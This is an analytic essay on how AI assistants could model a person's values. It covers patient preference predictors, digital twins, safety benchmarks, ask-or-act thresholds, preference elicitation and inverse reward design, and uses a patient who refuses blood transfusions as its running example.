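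The pattern behind the rule also appears among seriously ill patients. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a survey in which most of these patients said they would refuse treatment if they would survive with severe functional or cognitive impairment. It also cites a study in which only 30.2% of the orders in medical records agreed with the wishes patients had expressed, so even a crude rule might match patients' wishes more often than the records do.

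The rule makes its errors on people with unusual values. In one of the surveys behind it, 75% of adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that answer for everyone, so it is wrong about those who would want to be kept alive. It would also predict that Anna accepts a transfusion, because one would probably let her reason, remember and communicate again.

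### Machine predictions of treatment wishes

Newer predictors use data about the individual. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues, used survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used data likely to be in a medical record, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best model was right 70.6% of the time.

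That is a real improvement on partners, but the predictions are still wrong for about 3 people in 10, and the direction of the errors matters. Two predictors might each be wrong about 30 patients in 100, but doctors following one would resuscitate 30 people who would have refused, while doctors following the other would let 30 people die who wanted to live. A sample of 1,811 also reveals little about rare views, since a view that 1 person in 1,000 holds would appear in it about twice.

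In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in Singapore trained an agent based on GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions for them. They agreed with its decisions 86.7% of the time across five scenarios. This is higher than surrogates usually achieve, but the agent was applying preferences that participants had stated just one screen earlier, whereas surrogates often have to work from what they remember about other subjects. The study was also small and was mainly meant to explore what role people would want such an agent to have.

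Tests with simulated patients have a further limitation, because the way the choices are generated can exclude rules like Anna's. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, GPT-4 saw 28 cancer-treatment choices from each of 50 synthetic patients and correctly predicted about 70% of 20 others. It did better when the options differed more clearly. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, also by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, reports 80% accuracy on kidney transplants after GPT-4 saw five choices per patient. But the researchers had generated these kidney choices from a statistical model with a weight for each of a few features, so every simulated patient was compensatory and none could have had a rule like Anna's.

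Real people's judgements about who should receive a kidney give better support to simple models. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a small neural network fitted to 20 choices from each person predicted about 82% of that person's other choices. Large language models given the same 20 examples improved little or not at all. When people could also answer "undecided", the small network's accuracy was 76%. These participants were judging strangers, not deciding about their own treatment, but the result shows that a small model fitted to a few choices can learn more from them than a much larger model given the same choices as examples.

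### The personalised predictor and its critics

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more ambitious system, which would fine-tune a language model on material by or about a patient and ask it what the patient would choose. In a reply to their critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They regard the Swiss predictor as a similar system and note that two of their critics helped build it.

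Proponents argue partly by analogy that because language models can infer people's non-medical attitudes fairly well, they could probably infer medical ones from the right data. This is plausible when a medical decision depends on attitudes the person has expressed elsewhere, but least convincing when the decision depends on a value the data don't cover.

Critics also point out that nobody can fully check such a prediction, because a patient who has lost capacity cannot confirm it and may die without regaining capacity. Even a patient who recovers may have changed their mind because of the illness. Earp and colleagues accept this but reply that it applies equally to relatives' predictions. They recommend comparing all predictors on hypothetical scenarios and, where possible, studying people shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover.

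The second kind of study would be valuable because wishes change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. If each of them reversed the preference being predicted, a model that perfectly predicted recorded wishes would be right for only about 70% of patients when the decision had to be made.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises a sharper objection to personalised predictors, or P4s. If a patient's messages contain good evidence of their wishes, people can read that evidence directly. If they don't, the model has no reliable basis for a prediction. Anna's case fits this objection. A message in which she refuses red cells would settle the matter, and fine-tuning on her grocery orders could not replace it. But the objection gives too little weight to the work of finding such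 a message. A family with a day to decide will not read 40,000 messages, and a system that found and quoted the three relevant ones would be useful even if its own prediction were worthless.

Other objections would remain even if the predictions were accurate. Starke and his colleague Ralf Jox argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires applying the patient's own reasoning, and that a predictor cannot do this. In their view, a prediction that was right by statistical accident would not be enough. Doctors might still prefer an accurate guess to an inaccurate one, but a family could reasonably object if the guess rested only on the patient's age and postcode.

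The data can also lead to unfair predictions. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences. A predictor trained on these orders cannot separate the two causes. If it uses race, it may treat mistrust as a preference, and if it ignores race, it may miss a real difference in what people want.

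In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using a predictor, although participants worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not the patient's likely choice. Surrogates also wanted to keep the final decision, which conflicts with the aim of following the patient's wishes whenever the surrogate would choose differently.

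### Predicting how lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested on a large scale whether more data improves predictions of rare events. It used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables collected up to age 9, along with the outcomes at age 15 for some of the families, and asked them to predict the outcomes for the rest. The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's persistence, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training.

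The organisers scored each entry on a scale where 0 is the accuracy of predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did nearly as well. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

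Ordinary accuracy would have made these results look much better. If 6% of families are evicted, a prediction that no family will be evicted is 94% accurate but scores slightly below 0 on the organisers' scale.

The comparison gives some support to compact models, because thousands of extra variables added little to four. But the four also predicted poorly, so the result is no reason to trust them. The comparison also tested predictions of outcomes, such as eviction, rather than choices. A family's eviction depends on landlords, employers, illness and luck, so it could be unpredictable even to someone who knew exactly what the family wanted. Anna's refusal is a choice that depends mainly on her, and asking her one question would be enough to predict it.

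### Digital twins

In this field, a *digital twin* is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, based on a record of that person's earlier answers. Twins are the most general test of whether a large record of everyday answers predicts new ones, but the results depend on what researchers measure.

Suppose 60% of people would accept a treatment and 40% would refuse it. If each person's digital twin accepts at random 60% of the time, the twins match the population's acceptance rate, but each agrees with its person only 52% of the time. If every twin accepts, individual accuracy rises to 60%, but the predicted acceptance rate is 40 points too high. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) therefore treats matching a population and matching individuals as separate questions. An assistant needs to match the individual, even though matching the population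 is enough for polling.

Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions, and compared each person's answers with those of their digital twin. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were, so a twin's answer of 6 scores 0.833 if the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers on each question, to measure how well the twins captured differences between people.

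| What the twin knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins built from hundreds of a person's answers were hardly more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts, though the extra answers did help to rank people. The full twins' answers were also closer to the demographic twins' answers than to those of the people they represented. This matters little on typical questions, but it means that the twin of someone whose views differ from those of similar people often gives the group's answer.

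The main results came from GPT-4.1, now an old model, although several other models did no better overall. Park, Zou and colleagues have since revised their own study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), to use a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 Americans. It predicted other survey answers and the amounts people gave or contributed in five economic games with real money.

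| Prediction | Survey answers correct | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Twin with interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The survey result is a substantial success, but the best twin's score of 92% is less impressive than it looks, because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% on the same scale. Both scores are accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, a measure researchers often use and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes.

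The interviews did not help predict people's choices in the games. Those choices had a correlation of .90 when repeated two weeks apart, so people were not choosing at random. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money and reputation are involved. The sums were small, but the games were the only part of the accuracy test where choices had consequences, and the result suggests that success in predicting attitudes may not carry over to decisions.

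The study also suggests that fewer factors are needed to describe simulated people than real ones. The largest component explained 14% of the variation in real participants' survey answers, compared with 43% for demographic twins and 24% for the best-informed prompted twins. This adds to the doubts about the six factors that Shenfeld and colleagues found, because those factors came partly from language models playing the participants.

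Some of the evidence favours short profiles. Removing a random 80% of each interview lowered the accuracy of the interview-based twins only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Peng and colleagues found that a summary about a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well. Most of what predicts ordinary answers seems to fit on a few pages, but we can't tell from these averages whether the discarded text included a sentence needed to predict a person's choice in an emergency.

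Both studies have a result relevant to Anna. In Peng and colleagues' study, twins were more accurate for people who attended religious services moderately often than for those who attended most or least often. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews and surveys narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups defined by politics, education or income, but widened the gap between groups defined by religious attendance.

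### Testing a single grave constraint

An assistant may have been told the decisive fact and still fail to use it. *CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with short conversations. A user mentions a severe allergy, a phobia, a physical limitation or a trauma, together with three harmless facts. After three trivia questions, the user enthusiastically proposes something safe for most people but dangerous for this user, and asks for advice. The assistant passes if it takes the constraint into account.

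The benchmark has five versions of each conversation, with 337 cases per version. In some versions, other people also want to do the dangerous activity, such as a partner who has always wanted to try it. Alberts and colleagues tested ten models, and all of them did markedly worse when one such person was added. Adding three people with unrelated wishes had a much smaller effect, so the main cause was the conflict, not the longer conversation. Some models mentioned the danger and then recommended the activity anyway. A compensatory model would behave the same way, because it would let a partner's enthusiasm make up for an allergy.

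Telling the models to consider the user's personal risks and constraints improved the results significantly, while a general instruction to be helpful and harmless did not. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably fail less often. *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, a later benchmark by Yuchen Wu and colleagues (2025), covers 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas. Giving six language models background information about the user raised their safety scores by 43%. In both benchmarks, the assistant needed a relevant fact about the user more than a finer estimate of their general tastes.

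The 337 cases are just enough, by the arithmetic at the start of this section, to show an error rate below 1% on cases of this kind, if a model passes them all and the cases are independent. But in every case the user states the constraint outright and the request concerns it. An assistant that mentioned the allergy in every reply could do well even if it couldn't identify when an allergy matters.

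A better test would change one fact at a time. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) does this with medical cases, using four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each case appears once with no stated preference and 12 more times, each with a different statement from the patient, such as one saying that quality of life matters more than its length. The models report separately whether they acknowledged the patient's values and whether those values influenced the recommendation. They also rate how aggressive the recommended treatment is, so a tester can check whether the advice actually changed.

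The same design would work for the admission form. The assistant would fill it in once for Anna, who has said that she refuses red cells, and once for her sister, who has said that she accepts them. Everything else in their records would be identical. The assistant would fail the test if it left the box blank for both or ticked it for both. A third case could replace the form with a taxi booking, where Anna's refusal should make no difference.

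## When the assistant should act and when it should ask

A compact model that fails on high-stakes choices may still be good enough if the assistant never relies on it for them. The assistant could buy Anna's groceries without consulting her, but recognise that the stakes are higher with the admission form and ask her about it. This is probably the strongest reply to the problems in the previous sections, because the assistant only has to know when to ask. The model doesn't need extra factors, better weights or a test on hundreds of high-stakes choices.

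### The price of a question

Suppose the model's choice is wrong with probability p, an error causes a loss of L, and asking the principal costs c in time and annoyance. Acting then costs p × L on average, and asking costs c, provided that the principal's answer is right. Asking is better when

p × L > c

If a question costs 5 units, the rule gives these thresholds.

| Loss from an error | Ask if the chance of error is above |
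|---|---|
| 1 | Never |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% |

The assistant should never ask about groceries, because an error there does less harm than the question. It should ask about Ben's peanut choices, because his model's errors on ten of them do about 200 units of harm, while asking about all ten does 50. A model with a poor record on grave choices can therefore do little harm if the assistant asks whenever errors would do more harm than asking.

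The trouble is that p usually comes from the model. Suppose Anna's model scores ticking the box for blood products 10 points above leaving it blank. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a chance of about 1 in 22,000 that she would leave it blank. With 10,000 units at stake, the expected loss from ticking is 0.45, far below the loss from asking her, so the assistant ticks the box. In fact, Anna would certainly leave it blank. Her log contains nothing about blood, which causes both the error and the low estimate of its probability.

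The warning has to come from outside the model, but it can be crude. If the assistant knows that 1 patient in 200 refuses blood, the expected loss from ticking is 50 units, ten times the loss from asking. That estimate uses no information about Anna. A short list of situations in which the assistant always asks, such as surgery and anything irreversible, would also work.

### Choosing questions by what their answers change

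An assistant that has decided to ask still has to choose the question. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) addresses this problem for prenatal testing. Clinicians recommended testing to all women over 35, although the tests can cause a miscarriage and the best decision depends heavily on how a woman feels about that risk and about having a child with Down's syndrome. The decision has more than 70 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one.

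1. Start with a probability distribution over what the patient might value, estimated from earlier patients.
2. Find the strategy with the best average result under that distribution.
3. Estimate how much the patient would lose, on average, by following this strategy instead of the one that is best for her. If the loss is small enough, recommend the strategy and stop.
4. Otherwise, calculate how much the answer to each possible question would improve the decision on average. Ask the most valuable question, update the distribution and return to step 2.

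Suppose Carla's assistant is choosing between two clinics. The nearer one is worth 60 units to her. The farther one is worth 90 if she doesn't mind being away from her family and 20 if she does, and the assistant considers both equally likely. Without asking, it picks the nearer clinic, because the farther one averages 55. If it asks, it can pick the farther clinic when she doesn't mind being away and the nearer one when she does, for an average of 75. Asking gains her 15 units, which is more than the 5 she loses by being asked. Asking about morning appointments would gain her nothing if both clinics offer them, because her answer wouldn't change the choice.

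The method depends on the distribution in step 1. If every earlier patient accepted blood, the distribution may rule out a refusal, and the method would then assign no value to asking about blood.

*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that keeps a range for each unknown value, without probabilities, and picks the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose the nearer clinic is worth between 50 and 70 to Carla and the farther one between 20 and 90. She could lose up to 40 units (90 − 50) if the system picks the nearer clinic and up to 50 (70 − 20) if it picks the farther one, so it picks the nearer. It could then ask whether the farther clinic is worth more than 55. If she says yes, the system switches to the farther clinic and she can lose at most 15 (70 − 55). If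 she says no, it stays with the nearer one and she can lose at most 5 (55 − 50).

Boutilier and colleagues compared ways of choosing the next question to ask. Always halving the widest range gave the best theoretical guarantee, but concentrating on values relevant to the current recommendation worked much better in practice. They argue that a near-optimal decision often needs only a fraction of the information an optimal one does. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* likewise advises ignoring information that takes more effort to obtain than it is worth. Both support the idea that an assistant can manage with very incomplete knowledge of its principal.

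Minimax regret would lead the assistant to ask Anna about blood even if nobody knew how many people refuse it. The assistant would only need blood on its list of considerations, with a wide range of possible weights. But the method counts far-fetched possibilities as much as likely ones, so a long list with wide ranges would produce a great many questions.

### Terrain that was absent from training

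*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for treating a weight as unknown, instead of near zero, when the data never tested it. In the paper's example, Alice designs a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain no lava, so she forgets to penalise it, and a robot that follows her reward literally may drive through lava on a new map.

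Their method treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants.

1. Consider many possible true rewards, each with its own weights on the terrains.
2. Give a possible reward more probability if Alice's written reward would have led to good behaviour by that standard on the training maps.
3. On a new map, draw a sample of the probable rewards and choose the route that does best under the worst of them.

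Because the training maps had no lava, a positive weight on lava fits Alice's design as well as a negative one. The worst-case rule in step 3 therefore steers the robot around lava. Averaging the possible weights would not be enough, because if 10 and −10 are equally likely, the average is zero and the robot would take any short cut across the lava.

On test maps that were 5% lava, robots using this method largely avoided it, even when they had no lava detector and perceived each patch of ground as a list of 50 numbers. They did worse when a classifier had first labelled each patch as dirt, grass or target. An assistant that classifies the admission form as "routine paperwork" could likewise discard the details that signal danger.

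Anna's log is like the training maps because it is compatible with any weight on blood. But the worst-case rule needs a safe alternative, and either answer on the form could be disastrous. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes another cautious method, which compares each option with a reference point, but someone would have to know which answer on the form is safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their cautious robot would also avoid a pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

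The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, points out that this set can differ from the set the designer chose from. An assistant could therefore use a compact model to predict everyday choices and a much longer list of possible concerns to decide when to ask.

### Corrections that no known factor explains

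Even a long list can omit what matters to someone. Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the usual methods estimate which hypothesis is correct without considering whether any of them is (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*).

Their robot carries a cup, and people guide or push its arm to show what they want. The model assumes that a person takes an action with probability proportional to

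e^(−βC)

where C is the action's cost under a hypothesis about what the person cares about, and β measures how closely the person's actions fit that hypothesis. Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each input. If β is high for some hypothesis, a known factor explains the action. If it is low for all of them, the person is probably responding to something the model lacks, and the robot learns little or nothing from the action.

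Twelve people guided the robot's arm while keeping a cup of coffee away from a laptop, a factor in the robot's model. The robot had high confidence in the right explanation for 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, a factor missing from the model, the robot had low confidence in every explanation. But when they repeated this from a different starting position, some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were trying to keep the cup away from the laptop.

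In a later study with 12 participants, estimating β significantly reduced regret when people corrected something outside the robot's model, and it did no harm when they corrected something inside it.

Similarly, if Anna's assistant orders her a birthday cake and she cancels it, thrift could explain the cancellation, and the model may simply raise her weight on price. If the cake was free, there must be another reason. The assistant could ask why she cancelled, learn about her religion, and know to ask about blood transfusions long before the hospital sends its form.

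That question is worth 100 units if there is a 1% chance that the answer will later prevent a loss of 10,000. The ask-or-act rule still seems to forbid it, because a cake is worth about 1 unit and the burden of asking is 5. Chajewska and colleagues' calculation would also leave out this later benefit, since it counts only the decision at hand.

A missing factor is easier to detect in a compact model. Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive model can nearly always explain a single correction somehow, and so treats a missing factor as noise. A model with three factors can explain fewer corrections than one with 300.

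Once the assistant knows that a factor is missing, it has to learn that factor. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a person teaches a robot to avoid a laptop by moving the robot's arm a few times from above the laptop to somewhere safe. Anna could simply explain the missing factor to the assistant.

A robot can also look for gaps before anyone corrects it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu observe that people keep a factor steady across demonstrations when they are attending to it. If the distance to a laptop varies widely, the person either doesn't care about it or neglected it. The robot says which factor it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations. In their *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot instead asks the person to choose between two movements that differ in the neglected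 factor. In simulation, this beat a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

Both methods start from a list of candidate factors, and a language model helps remove those that seem irrelevant to the task. A model using common sense would keep blood on a list for surgery but might well drop religion from a list for ordering cake. Variation alone can't identify a factor that never came up in the data either, because such a factor doesn't vary.

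### Confidence that grows with the wrong data

Some personalised reward models now estimate their uncertainty about each user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents a person's preferences as a bell curve instead of a single point. Each comparison provides an estimate with its own variance, and more precise estimates get more weight. The curve is wide for someone who has made only three comparisons or whose choices point in several directions.

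On PRISM, the model's probabilities differed from how often it was right by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a single model shared by everyone. Accuracy rose only from 60.1% to 61.8%, but the better probabilities matter more here because the ask-or-act rule depends on them.

However, the uncertainty covers only the person's position among the shared factors. If every comparison is equally precise, the width of the bell curve shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so after 10,000 choices it is a hundredth of its width after one. Anna's long log would give the model a very precise estimate of her weights but no information about blood. The model's confidence also falls when the factors a person cares about favour different answers, but that doesn't help if they all favour the treatment.

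A model could be perfectly calibrated on consent forms and still be wrong about Anna. If 1 patient in 200 refuses blood, it could give every patient a 99.5% chance of consenting. That is good enough for deciding whether to ask, because the 0.5% chance of refusal is ten times the threshold for asking when the potential loss is 10,000. However, Lee and colleagues, like nearly everyone else, measured calibration on everyday comparisons rather than consent forms.

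### Letting people edit the model

The principal could read what the model has inferred and correct it, instead of waiting for the assistant to find the right question. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a system that makes this possible. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into ten named dimensions. These include moral integrity, privacy and adherence to tradition for moral dilemmas, and emotional depth and humour for films. The system then finds the direction in a text's embedding that corresponds to each name.

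The researchers tested it with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. Each person made 20 choices. In each study, one group only made choices. A second group also saw three statements about themselves after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and could keep or remove each one. A third group could change the strength of each statement, for example from "like" to "love". The table gives the gain in held-out accuracy in percentage points.

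| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding kept or removed statements | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding changes in strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The 0.7-point loss is within the noise, and the gains are statistically significant. The last two rows measure improvements over the named dimensions alone, so the edits added information that 20 choices had not supplied. The edits helped most after the first few choices and less as choices accumulated, which is encouraging for an assistant with a new principal.

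The first row is good evidence for compact models. The named dimensions also predicted choices at least as well as the ten largest principal components, even though they explained only about 15% of the variation among the options. The principal components explained 26% for dilemmas and 31% for films.

In every condition, people preferred the profiles that included their edits, even for films in the keep-or-remove group, where the edits didn't improve accuracy. An assistant therefore shouldn't take a principal's approval of a profile as proof that the profile predicts their choices.

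Anna could use such a system to raise her weight on tradition, but no weight would express her refusal of red cells. She would have to state the refusal herself. Reading the profile might prompt her to, since she would probably notice that it never mentions her faith. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested edits to the preset dimensions, so their results do not show how often people notice an omission.

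### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the general problem in 1954. Suppose a formula based on age, profession and personality gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the formula's prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but a broken leg is decisive when it happens, and we can recognize that without data on other professors with broken legs.

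Anna's refusal of red cells is a broken leg in this sense. But people who can override a formula usually do so too often, which is a reason for an assistant not to override its model every time it spots a special circumstance. In 1984, Leli and Filskov compared clinicians with a statistical rule for detecting progressive brain damage. The rule was right in 83% of new cases. When clinicians saw the rule's results but made the final decision themselves, the inexperienced ones were right in 68% of cases and the experienced ones in 75%. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed such studies in 1989 and concluded that clinicians see too many exceptions. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li later found the same pattern in hiring, where managers who more often overruled a job test ended up with workers who left sooner.

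If an assistant left the box blank because Anna's calendar shows Witness meetings, it would take the same risk as those clinicians, since it would also leave the box blank for her sister.

When the assistant suspects that the model is wrong about a choice, asking is safer than overriding the model because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary question instead of an error. If 10,000 units are at stake and each question uses up 5, asking is worthwhile when more than 1 alarm in 2,000 is real. The evidence on overriding is therefore a reason to let the model decide everyday choices and to ask the principal about suspected exceptions.

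### When asking fails

Frequent false alarms still wear people out. Anna makes about 5,000 logged choices a year, so an assistant that wrongly flags 5% of them would interrupt her nearly five times a week. She may start approving requests without reading them, and an unread question protects her from nothing. If she reads a share a of the questions and approves the rest unread, the rule becomes

a × p × L > c

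Needless questions take time to answer, and they can also make her less likely to read the important ones. Suppose a year of them lowers the chance that she reads the admission form from 99% to 97%. The model is certain to be wrong about that form, so the drop means an average loss of 200 units, as much as she loses by answering 40 questions.

Because people partly construct their preferences as they answer, the question can also sway the answer. Chajewska and colleagues note that even the order in which an interviewer raises or lowers a probability affects the final value. This matters little when a person is nearly indifferent, because either option is then about equally good. But for someone like Carla, whose choice of treatment depends on the leaflet, the assistant's wording could determine what she chooses. The assistant could ask the question both ways and tell her if her answers conflict.

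If Anna is unconscious after a crash, the assistant cannot ask her and can only rely on an earlier statement or a relative, and relatives predict treatment wishes correctly only about two thirds of the time. Many Witnesses carry a signed card for this reason. Her planned operation is easier, because the assistant has weeks to ask her. It can also leave the form unsubmitted for a day, which neither accepts nor refuses blood. When such a delay is possible, the assistant should wait for a slow reply rather than guess.

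### Local preferences or a broad model

One view is that an assistant needs only local preferences, meaning those relevant to the task at hand, and a willingness to ask about the rest. The work on elicitation supports this view, since Carla's assistant could choose a clinic well after one question about her family. Most choices that are grave for one person are also grave for nearly everyone. A capable language model has learned that surgery, inheritance and large irreversible payments deserve a question, and that some patients refuse blood, so it can ask Anna about such things without any information about her.

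The opposing view is that an assistant needs a broad model of a person's values even to recognise what is grave *for that person*. An assistant that doesn't know Anna's religion would see no reason to ask her about a free birthday cake. It can also need this knowledge to word a question well. Since September 2026, "Do you accept blood products?" has been too broad a question for a Witness who accepts plasma but refuses red cells, and an assistant that doesn't know the distinction might record a misleading yes.

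The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a model can consider many factors without weighting them precisely. For the admission form, the assistant needs to know that people differ about accepting blood and that a mistake would be terrible, but it doesn't need to estimate how strongly Anna objects. A general language model can supply these considerations while the fitted model of Anna stays small. Calling the whole system a compact value model, however, leaves out the language model, which is the larger part of it.

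General knowledge about people doesn't help the assistant recognize a value peculiar to one person. Suppose Dev promised his dying father never to sell a worthless-looking watch. No survey of human values would identify the watch as important, and an assistant relying on a compact model would list it for sale with the rest of his clutter. The assistant might find the promise in an old message if it searches widely before acting, or Dev might mention it if asked at the start whether there is anything the assistant should never do for him. That question uses 5 units and could be the best one the assistant asks, but it works only if Dev thinks of the watch.
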